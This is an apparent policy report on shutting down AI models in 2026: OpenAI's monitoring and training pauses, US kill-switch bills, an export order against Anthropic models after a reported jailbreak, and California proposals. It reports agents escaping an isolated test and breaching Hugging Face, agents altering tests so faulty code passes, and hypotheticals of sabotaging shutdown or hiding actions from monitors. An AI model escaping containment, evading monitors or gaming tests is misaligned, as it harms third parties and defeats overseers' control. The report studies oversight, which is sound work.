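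Monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI put the extra computation at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* also explains that the figure applies only to the work the system covers. If half of a company's inference were monitored, for example, the extra computation would equal about 10 per cent of its total inference compute. A developer that monitors its models therefore has less computing power left for research and customers than a rival that does not.

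### Pausing a whole training programme

Stopping a suspicious job is an emergency measure. The company can do it before anyone knows what went wrong, and can restart the job if the alarm was false. Management pauses a training programme when it decides it does not yet have enough evidence that continuing is safe. The pause may cover dozens of jobs that have shown no sign of trouble, and it may last for weeks.

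Monitoring informs decisions about both pauses and emergency stops. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks signs of misbehaviour throughout a reinforcement learning run and uses them when deciding whether to continue or change it. A rising number of minor flags could justify a pause even if none justified an emergency stop.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported pauses in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that came before the July breach was publicly known, and the company's August post describes several that came after. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), which reports the restart of its largest training run, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) give the dates of two others.

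| Company | When | What stopped | How it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before 20 July | Staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks | Limited access returned after OpenAI added safeguards |
| OpenAI | Immediately after the July breach | Frontier inference in research clusters, for jobs that could run code or use tools with access to the internet | Job by job, with many Astra jobs still on hold on 18 August |
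| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | On hold as of 18 August | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| Anthropic | Reported 31 August | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | The training environments, after several weeks |
| OpenAI | Late September | Some training, evaluation and inference involving tools, for its most capable models | 1 October, with the models disconnected from the internet |

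The Insider called the September pause OpenAI's second in three months, after the one that followed the July breach. That count leaves out the withdrawal of the long-running model, which affected staff using the model but did not affect its training.

In that earlier case, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests before internal release had not revealed. The company took it offline, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that examines a whole session instead of single actions. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all those they missed as low severity.

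The pauses after the July breach were mostly about containment. OpenAI restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume safely. On 7 August it concluded that its then-unreleased model Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and applied its strictest security rules to all work on the model. When moving paused work to more secure systems, the company prioritized safety and alignment research.

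None of these pauses stopped all AI development at OpenAI. While its largest run was on hold, the company carried out smaller training runs and evaluations to test the safeguards. It could also withhold a finished model without pausing work on others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By early December, OpenAI had published safety documentation for GPT-6.2.

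### Promises to pause

A pause after an incident is easier to defend inside a company than a promise to pause if certain conditions arise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (both 2026). The argument for this condition is that if a careful developer stops alone, its rivals will produce the most capable models, and the pause may delay dangerous systems very little. A developer with a large lead can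 stop for a time without losing its position.

This argument has some force for long pauses, but the condition makes the promise least likely to apply when competition is closest, which is when a company has the strongest reason to cut corners. The events of the following summer suggest that the argument matters less for short pauses. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August without waiting for its competitors to do the same. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said around the same time that it did not need to slow down, although by the end of August Anthropic had disclosed its own, more limited pauses.

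These short pauses are weak evidence of whether either company would stop for a year. Each company also kept the power to decide when it had done enough to resume. In its August post, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on severe risks, to bring the new safeguards together across training and deployment. Outsiders could hold the company to a written rule of that kind, but OpenAI could rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its own.

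### Can outsiders trust the developer to use it?

Nearly all the public information about Control Room comes from OpenAI. The company has not published independent measurements of how fast the system works under different conditions, or an independent assessment of whether jobs could bypass it. CIOL points out that OpenAI also has not said how often it has used Control Room to end a job, or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

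OpenAI's test of its monitors has the same limitation. The company replayed the recorded behaviour of the July agents with the new monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But no outside group has published a validation of this result. The test also used an incident that OpenAI's engineers had already studied, which is easier to detect than a new one.

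The original incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, so better detectors alone would not have caught it. An outside check of an in-lab shutdown would therefore need to establish which jobs are monitored and how well the monitors work.

The September incident is stronger evidence, though it is only one case, because the monitors had to detect real behaviour as it happened and did so within 15 minutes. OpenAI also disclosed that stopping the run then took hours. A company that wanted only to advertise its safety system would have had reason to leave that out, so the disclosure makes the rest of OpenAI's account somewhat more credible.

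Outsiders could test the stopping mechanism without access to the weights. An auditor could start harmless jobs, order stops at random times and measure how long each model kept producing output. The auditor could then take Control Room offline and check that the engines rejected every request. Testing the monitors would take more work because the auditor would need realistic examples of misbehaviour that OpenAI had not used to develop them.

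Another objection is that a developer loses money and time whenever it stops its own models. Expensive chips may sit idle, a release may be delayed, and a competitor may move ahead. The teams that respond to OpenAI's most serious alerts include researchers, who may want their experiment to continue. Decisions on whether the company's safeguards are sufficient may go to its Safety Advisory Group, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both bodies belong to the same organisation.

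The rule for unresolved alerts partly counters this incentive, because the teams must show that an alarm is false before they continue, and uncertainty favours stopping. The arrangement for staff using the long-running model is weaker. Its monitor can pause a session and alert the user, but the user may resume after judging the alarm to be false. This avoids long interruptions from false alarms, but it leaves the decision with someone who wants the task finished.

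OpenAI's conduct is also evidence that a developer will sometimes use its own switch. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, praises the company for taking the long-running model offline and describing its failures in detail. He quotes an OpenAI employee who said that staff valued the model and that withdrawing it slowed the company's work.

Mowshowitz rejects monitoring as a medium- or long-term solution. He argues that if a model is willing to break its restrictions to complete a task, catching each attempt doesn't change that willingness, and later models will be better at such attempts. OpenAI treats monitoring as one of several layers, alongside isolation and training models to behave as intended. It relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least certain of a model's behaviour. Using several layers reduces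 the harm that one missed warning could do, but it doesn't solve the problem Mowshowitz describes. Control Room can enforce a stop only after a person or a monitor has detected that the job needs one.

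## US bills requiring developers to be able to shut models down

No federal law required OpenAI to build Control Room, and none prevents the company from removing it. This is the main argument for requiring developers to be able to shut their models down. Ted Lieu's office points out that developers of the most powerful models have no obligation to keep a working way to intervene when a system behaves dangerously.

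Lawmakers drafting a shutdown requirement have to decide which companies it covers, what those companies must be able to stop, and whether the government may order a shutdown or must leave that decision to the company. California's legislature chose one set of answers in 2024, and members of Congress proposed others in 2026.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, applied mainly to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. It would also have had to describe in writing the conditions for doing so.

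A full shutdown meant halting the model's training, the model itself and any modified versions of it. A developer would therefore have needed a way to stop training, which a permission check on inference would probably not interrupt.

For finished models, the duty covered only copies that the developer controlled. A developer that published a model's weights would not have had to stop the copies on other people's computers, which are the hardest to stop. Without this exemption, no company could have lawfully released an open-weight model of that size, since nobody can recall a downloaded file.

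SB 1047 would also have applied to companies that run large computing clusters. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using. The bill therefore combined an in-lab shutdown with a compute cutoff. If a developer could not or would not stop a dangerous training run, the cloud company could have stopped it. If the developer trained on its own chips, no cloud company would have been able to do so.

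The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in high-risk settings.

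Newsom was right that cost is a crude measure of danger, but a rule based on where a model is used would miss a model that no customer has used yet. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on a research model inside OpenAI.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement and no requirements for computing clusters. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A developer would have to maintain an off switch only if it chose to include one in its framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on written safety plans and incident reports and doesn't require developers to be able to shut their models down. Newsom returned to the idea only in September 2026, when he ordered a panel of experts to study kill switches.

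### The four capabilities in the AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, numbered H.R. 9917, would create the duty at the federal level. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to issue a rule for the companies it covers. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's cyber-defence agency. The rule would require each company to maintain the technical ability to:

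1. stop inference on the model;
2. end users' access to it;
3. suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk;
4. shut the model down.

The bill doesn't define "shut down", so it is unclear what the fourth ability adds to the first. Shutting down a model might also include ending the programs around it, such as an agent's harness, which can keep running after inference stops.

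The Secretary would also have to weigh the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure and consider measures that match the severity and immediacy of the risk. These range from slowing the model or reducing its computing power to suspending it or moving dependent services to a backup.

The bill only requires the Secretary to consider these intermediate measures, but summaries make them sound compulsory. Lieu's office describes a requirement to be able to "throttle" a system, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists reducing computing power and disabling individual capabilities among the abilities companies would have to maintain. If the final rule omitted these measures, a company that could only turn a faulty model completely off would still comply, which would be a poor outcome for a hospital that could have managed with a slower model.

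The bill sets no time limit for the four capabilities. Unless the rule added a deadline, a company that took a day to stop inference might satisfy the duty as well as one that took 35 seconds. The bill also doesn't require companies to test their switches regularly. CISA would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting models down within 180 days of enactment, three months after the mandatory rule is due.

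### Which companies the bill covers

H.R. 9917 has two coverage tests. The first is that the AI system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at prevailing US cloud prices. If renting a chip cost $2 an hour, $100 million would buy 50 million chip-hours, or about 104 days on 20,000 chips.

If the price fell to $1 an hour, the same computing would cost $50 million, and the model would fall below the threshold. SB 1047 dealt with this by using prices at the start of training. H.R. 9917 does not specify which date's prices to use, so a model might stop being covered as chips became cheaper, even though it was just as dangerous.

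Under the second test, the company must operate the system, or a product that incorporates it, and offer it to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have together earned at least $500 million in gross revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year.

Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* takes the bill's revenue requirement to mean revenue from a particular model. On that reading, a model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the duty could not apply to it until January 2028, when the developer might already have replaced it. The law would therefore not cover each new model during its first months in public use, when its developer knows least about how it will behave.

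The other reading adds together the revenue from all of a company's advanced AI systems, so the law would cover a large developer's new model from its first day. The sponsors presumably want this result, but the bill's definition of covered technology refers to "an artificial intelligence system" in the singular, which supports the narrower reading. SB 53 avoids the problem by counting a company's total revenue, and a similar change to H.R. 9917 would take one sentence.

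The Secretary might also be able to fix it, since the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. The Secretary would consider the cost to small businesses, the capabilities of the models and their importance to national security. These updates could keep the law current as the technology changes, without Congress having to amend it, but a Secretary who disliked the law could also use them to raise the thresholds until they excluded most companies.

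A covered company need not have trained the model, although the sponsors speak of "developers". A cloud company that hosts another firm's model could qualify if it earned enough from it, and so could a software company with a successful product built on another firm's model. These companies could cut off their own customers but could not stop the copies that the original developer runs.

Ted Lieu's office says he thinks the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. That seems correct for a developer that only publishes weights for download, because it doesn't operate the model for anyone else. But a company that sells access to an open-weight model on its own servers is in the same position as any other host. When updating the definitions, the Secretary would also have to consider how companies release their weights, so a later rule could apply more broadly.

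A start-up that had spent $100 million on computing but earned little would be exempt from the duty, however capable its model. The bill also exempts anyone who offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Low revenue is a reasonable sign that few people depend on a model, but an agent can break into someone's network even if its developer has no paying customers.

### Training and internal models

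The four capabilities do not include stopping training, which is the clearest difference from SB 1047. The definition of covered technology also refers to a system "developed" with a given amount of computing power, which fits a finished model better than one still in training. A run that has so far used only $60 million of computing would fall below the threshold in any case.

The ability to stop inference might fill part of the gap. If it covered the company's research clusters, it would halt reinforcement learning, but not the earliest stage of training.

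The omission matters less than it might appear, because developers can already stop their own training runs, as OpenAI and Anthropic did several times in 2026. The larger problem is that the bill may not apply to unreleased models. It covers only companies that make "such technology" available to third parties. If that phrase refers to each model separately, the bill would not cover a model used only by the company's own staff, however much it cost to train. This is one reason to doubt the claim by Lieu's office that the bill addresses the July breach.

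### What counts as an incident

The government's emergency power under H.R. 9917 depends on a "covered incident", and only one of the four kinds of incident requires that someone has been harmed.

| Covered incident | Is harm required? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No | An agent changes a setting so that the stop command fails |
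| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Yes | An agent managing a power grid causes a long blackout |
| Concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | An agent deletes its own entries from a log |
| A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | No | An agent removes a safety restriction without permission |

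Including incidents without harm makes sense because a model could disable its own off switch before it does any damage. If the government had to wait for ten deaths before acting, the switch might no longer work when it was needed.

The last category is very broad, though. Programming agents sometimes alter a test so that faulty code passes, instead of repairing the code. The developer did not intend that goal, so on a literal reading each case is a loss-of-control scenario. The developer would have to report each case to the Secretary within 15 days of learning of it, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order. Since any order must be proportionate, a total shutdown over one altered test would be hard to defend. But the duty to report has no proportionality limit, and thousands of trivial reports could make the few important ones hard to find.

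The first category also applies no matter who interferes with the shutdown. An employee who ignored an instruction to stop a model could cause a covered incident even if the model had worked as intended.

The bill is less clear about deliberate misuse. If a criminal uses a model to attack a bank, the criminal intends the result but the developer does not. The harm category covers conduct "unintended by a developer or operator", and the bill doesn't define "operator". If it is enough that the developer didn't intend the attack, the government could act once the damage reached $100 million. If the operator's intent also counts, and the criminal is the operator, the attack might not qualify.

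All four categories exclude anything that happens during red-teaming or "other structured testing". Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses, and the bill's definition specifies a controlled environment that simulates real conditions. Without this exclusion, a company would have to report the failures its tests were meant to produce, which would give it a reason to test less.

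If a system escapes from a test, a company could argue that the exclusion still applies because everything the system did was part of the test. The government could reply that the environment was no longer controlled once the system got out, and that attacking a stranger's computers is not testing. The government's reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company facing an order would have good reason to dispute that reading. Adding a sentence that limits the exclusion to activity inside the test environment would remove most of the doubt.

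### From an incident to an order

If the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may order the company to use any of the four required capabilities. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency explains that the government would have no shutdown button of its own and no direct access to the company's servers.

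It would have to do so "as soon as practicable". It would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where possible, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The department would then check compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data.

The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after an incident has happened. Some categories of incident don't require harm, and an attempt to evade monitoring would be enough. A dangerous capability discovered in a laboratory test wouldn't qualify if the model hadn't yet misused it. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the power more broadly in a statement from Lieu's office, saying that the bill lets the government act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" in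 the part about graduated measures that companies might have to maintain, not as the condition for an emergency order.

A company could challenge an order, but the model would stay off in the meantime. The company would have 48 hours after the order was issued to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and a request left unanswered would count as denied. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. Federal courts can ordinarily suspend an agency's decision while they review it, and H.R. 9917 does not expressly remove that power.

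Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense for a model that is causing damage, because even a few days' delay could defeat the purpose. But if the order is a mistake, the company and its customers could lose a service for a week before anyone answers their objections. H.R. 9917 also sets no expiry date for an order and doesn't list what a company must show before it can restart the model, leaving that decision to the Secretary's discretion.

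### Penalties

Violating the general duties, such as maintaining the four capabilities, would carry a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and violating the emergency provisions, including an order to stop, up to $20 million a day. Before imposing either penalty, the Secretary would have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and consider the seriousness of the violation, the company's efforts to comply and any earlier violations. A company that corrected a minor violation or technical defect within 30 days of discovering it would not have broken the law.

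The larger fine would be severe for a company near the revenue threshold, which could owe $500 million after 25 days of defiance. But a company with annual revenue above $7.3 billion takes in more than $20 million a day, so a very large developer might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a while than to stop its main product. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court. A judge's order to comply would probably be a stronger threat than the fine, but getting one would take longer than an emergency allows.

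The public might learn little about any of this, because the bill exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. The Secretary would have to report each emergency order to Congress, but would not have to report incidents that did not lead to one. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report candidly, but it also makes it harder for other developers to learn from their failures. Lieu's office gives such learning as a purpose of the reporting rule.

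### The sponsors' case

Lieu argues that AI systems can now carry out financial transactions or control transport, and that some may resist human intervention. He wants the government to have "clear authority and process" to shut them down. His office contrasts such authority with an earlier case in which the Department of Commerce had to use an export law against two Anthropic models. Moran says AI should keep advancing as long as people remain able to control what they build.

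Some supporters argue that the duty would help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares it to the brakes on a car, which let people drive fast. He expects developers who can shut down their agents to release products sooner and win customers in riskier markets. If he is right, the best developers will build switches without a law, as OpenAI did. A legal duty would matter mainly for companies that expect to gain more by skimping on safety, and it would prevent them from undercutting the others.

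Lieu's office also cites polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down these systems. Wide support for the principle does not settle the disputes over thresholds, incidents and appeals, which account for most of the difficulties with H.R. 9917.

### Kennedy's emergency button

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch and let the company, rather than the government, decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy is particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. He fears that, in the worst case, a model could escape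 effective human control.

Under both bills, the company would operate the shutdown mechanism. H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary order a reluctant company to use it, while Kennedy's bill would leave the decision to the company, which would lose money by shutting its model down. Kennedy's approach avoids giving an official the power to turn off a private company's product, a power that could be abused for political reasons. A requirement tied to sale would do little about a model that a company keeps for its own research.

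On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He said Congress should understand the technology better first, and that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, such as tools that analyze drug prescriptions.

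Careful drafting can address much of this concern. Under H.R. 9917, a doctor who used prescription software would have no duty to build anything, and neither would the software's maker unless it met the coverage tests. Even with these tests, if the prescription software in Paul's example relies on a large company's model, shutting down that model could disable the software too. The backup systems that H.R. 9917 mentions would help if the final rule required them.

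Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay. He conceded that his bill was imperfect but said lawmakers would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts", according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. OpenAI's later announcement of Control Room weakened the technical case for waiting, since it described a central stop already working in a large company's research systems. H.R. 9917's unclear wording better supports Paul's caution, though a committee could clarify it by amending the bill.

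### Where the bills stand

Rand Paul's objection blocked the fast route for John Kennedy's AI "kill switch" bill, but the Senate could still take up the bill through a committee or an ordinary vote. "Killed" is therefore too strong a word in the title of Touchberry (2026), *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. Touchberry called the episode the latest failure by Congress to advance AI legislation.

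On 24 September, Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill also called the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. H.R. 9917 was introduced on 23 July and referred to a committee, its latest reported step.

The House had little time to act on any of the three bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in mid-September that the House had one week left before a break that would last until after the November elections. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, had just said that Congress should not rush AI legislation. President Trump had dismissed calls for strong regulation and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". But he had also suggested that there should always be something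 to stop AI systems, so it is harder to predict whether he would support a narrow shutdown duty.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler took a lighter approach in the Stop Rogue AI Act, which they announced on 9 September. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for finding, tracking and controlling AI agents. These guidelines could help a company find out which agents it has running, which it needs to know before it can stop them.

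The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that has not become law by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

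## Government powers to order a halt

Six weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the US government used export law to make a company cut off its customers' access to two AI models. Export law exists mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals.

A power to order a halt lets an official decide when a company must stop its model, whereas a duty to be able to halt applies in advance and leaves that decision to the company. Similarly, building rules require an office block to have fire exits, but a fire officer needs a separate power to order everyone out. Kennedy's bill would create only the duty. The export order relied only on a power, and it worked because Anthropic, like any company that sells access to a model, could already refuse its customers' requests.

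The case for giving governments this power is that a company may be unwilling or unable to act on its own. It may refuse because stopping a popular model costs money, or because it believes the government has misjudged the danger. It may also lack information. An intelligence agency might learn from secret sources that a foreign group is using a model to prepare an attack, while the developer sees only ordinary-looking requests for code.

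An order to the developer can solve both problems, but it achieves little if the developer has lost control of its systems. The government would then have to order someone else to act, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips or the owner of the building. Officials can also be mistaken, so it matters what evidence they need to issue an order and how a company can challenge it.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

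In the spring of 2026 the White House first tried asking Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials seemed to fear that the wrong people would get access to those abilities. They also worried that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve both the government and more customers.

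Transformer's Shakeel Hashim argued that the White House had no specific authority to block a model's release and no clear threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that would have worsened its relations with the government. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

The next intervention was a binding order. Anthropic released Fable 5, its most capable public model to date, on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a government directive, which it described the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government cited national security authorities and told Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside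 the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The order came from the Commerce Department, according to AI Central's newsletter *The AI Landscape* (2026). In its statement, Anthropic calls the order an export control directive but does not name the statute or regulation behind it. US export rules have long treated the release of some controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export". The wording about foreign nationals fits that idea, since a French engineer in San Francisco would lose access just as a customer in Paris would.

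CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. According to AI Central, Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not verify the citizenship of so many users. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners in the United States. Many customers also build a model into their own products, and Anthropic may know nothing about the people who use those products.

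For customers, the result was the same as a halt order on both models. Anthropic's other models stayed available. As the company described it, the directive did not require Anthropic to delete the weights or stop its American staff from using the models.

### The disputed evidence

The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards are meant to prevent. AI Central says that Amazon researchers had reported the jailbreak, and that it showed Fable 5 finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them.

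Anthropic described a much milder technique, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that people who defend computer systems use this ability every day.

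The company also distinguished between narrow jailbreaks, which get some forbidden information out of a model in specific circumstances, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually. It planned to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to keep customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect and study attacks.

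Anthropic was losing customers' goodwill and had a strong incentive to play down the danger. The government may also have had evidence that it did not share. But the company's main objection holds even if it understated the danger of this jailbreak. Every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so if one such gap justified withdrawing a model, almost no new model could stay on the market. A government with the power to halt models therefore needs some way to measure how serious a jailbreak is.

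The order was also poorly suited to the danger, because a jailbreak works as well for an American citizen as for anyone else. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's citizenship, it could have complied fully while American criminals kept using the jailbreak.

### Nineteen days

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access worldwide on 1 July. The suspension had lasted 19 days and affected every consumer, software developer and business that used the two models. Anthropic referred to a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" but did not say how many had used Fable 5 in the three days after its release.

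AI Central lists the terms on which the models returned. Anthropic added a classifier, a separate program that screens for the reported technique and blocks it in over 99 per cent of cases. Customers at first got only half their usual weekly allowance. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved US organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Anthropic also proposed a common scale for scoring jailbreak severity, which could supply the threshold the June order lacked.

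The episode shows that the government can use existing law to remove a closed model from public use within hours, at least if the company obeys. Export law would be harder to use against an open-weight model, because US export controls generally do not cover information that is already public.

Export law also shaped what the government could ask for, because officials had to present the problem as one of foreign access, whatever they thought of the model itself. The directive, as Anthropic described it, set no public test for when the models could return, and the company and the government worked out the terms in talks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. It advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways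 to check users' nationality. A company with such checks could obey a similar order without cutting off all its users.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order met none of those standards. H.R. 9917 would create a process, but it might not have applied here, because a jailbreak that researchers report before anyone has used it to cause harm does not clearly fit any of the bill's four kinds of incident.

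After June, the government put more effort into the period before release. An executive order of 2 June had already invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. On 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to about twenty partner organisations that the government had vetted. Holding back an unreleased model disrupts far fewer people than withdrawing a released one, because no customers depend on it yet. But these arrangements were voluntary, so they would not stop a developer determined to go ahead.

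### Newsom's order and the California report

California took up the question after the Hugging Face breach and other incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems. On 18 September, Governor Newsom told the state's Government Operations Agency and Office of Emergency Services to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of the measures he asked about had been in SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024.

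Newsom's order called for a study of whether a legal requirement for a kill switch would be technically feasible and effective, and whether outsiders could keep verifying that the switch worked. The order did not itself require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the order also called for a study of whether independent auditors should work on site at the largest developers.

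The Government Operations Agency published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised the agency: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's office summarises the recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to prepare ways to contain and shut down their models, with independent verification, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

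The developer would be first responsible for containing a fault as soon as it found one. The state would step in only if there was a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and the company could not or would not act. These details come from Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language news report on the plan. An order would remain binding while the company appealed it in court.

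This division of work lets the company, which can see the systems, act first, and it gives the state a fairly clear reason for taking over. But it may be hard to establish during an emergency that the company "could not or would not" act. A company that says it has the problem under control might be right, and the state would need enough technical staff to judge.

California's power could also apply earlier than the one in H.R. 9917, which depends on an incident that has already happened. Al Bayan describes a power to act against an imminent catastrophic threat, so a state official might be able to stop a model that was about to cause serious harm, even if it had not yet evaded a monitor or injured anyone.

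The report recommends several other changes to support the halt power.

| Subject | Existing state law | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Ability to shut models down | No general requirement | Developers of large AI systems must demonstrate it |
| Emergency halt order | No such power in SB 53 | The state may order an immediate shutdown, which stands during an appeal |
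| Outside checks | A new framework for independent verification organisations | Mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| AI that helps to design new AI | No specific limit in SB 53 | Developers disclose the computing power they use for it, and the state may cap it |

The shorter deadlines matter because the state cannot order a halt over an incident it has not heard about. Under a 15-day limit, a cyberattack could begin and end before the company had to report it. Even 24 hours is a long time when an agent can take many actions a minute. This is another reason to leave the first response to the developer. The state's power would be more useful in a slower emergency, or in a dispute with a company that wanted to keep its model running.

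The threshold for reporting may matter as much as the deadline. State law defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If legislators used the same definition for halt orders, an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. Newsom's September order asked for reports on a wider range of incidents in which developers lose control of a model, and the report recommends expanding them.

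### What a California shutdown would involve

According to Al Bayan, companies would work with cloud providers to prepare shutdown plans that cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access to a model. The plans would go further than H.R. 9917 because they would cover training.

A joint plan helps little if the developer refuses to act, since the developer may also refuse to call the provider. To cover that case, the law would have to let the state order the provider directly.

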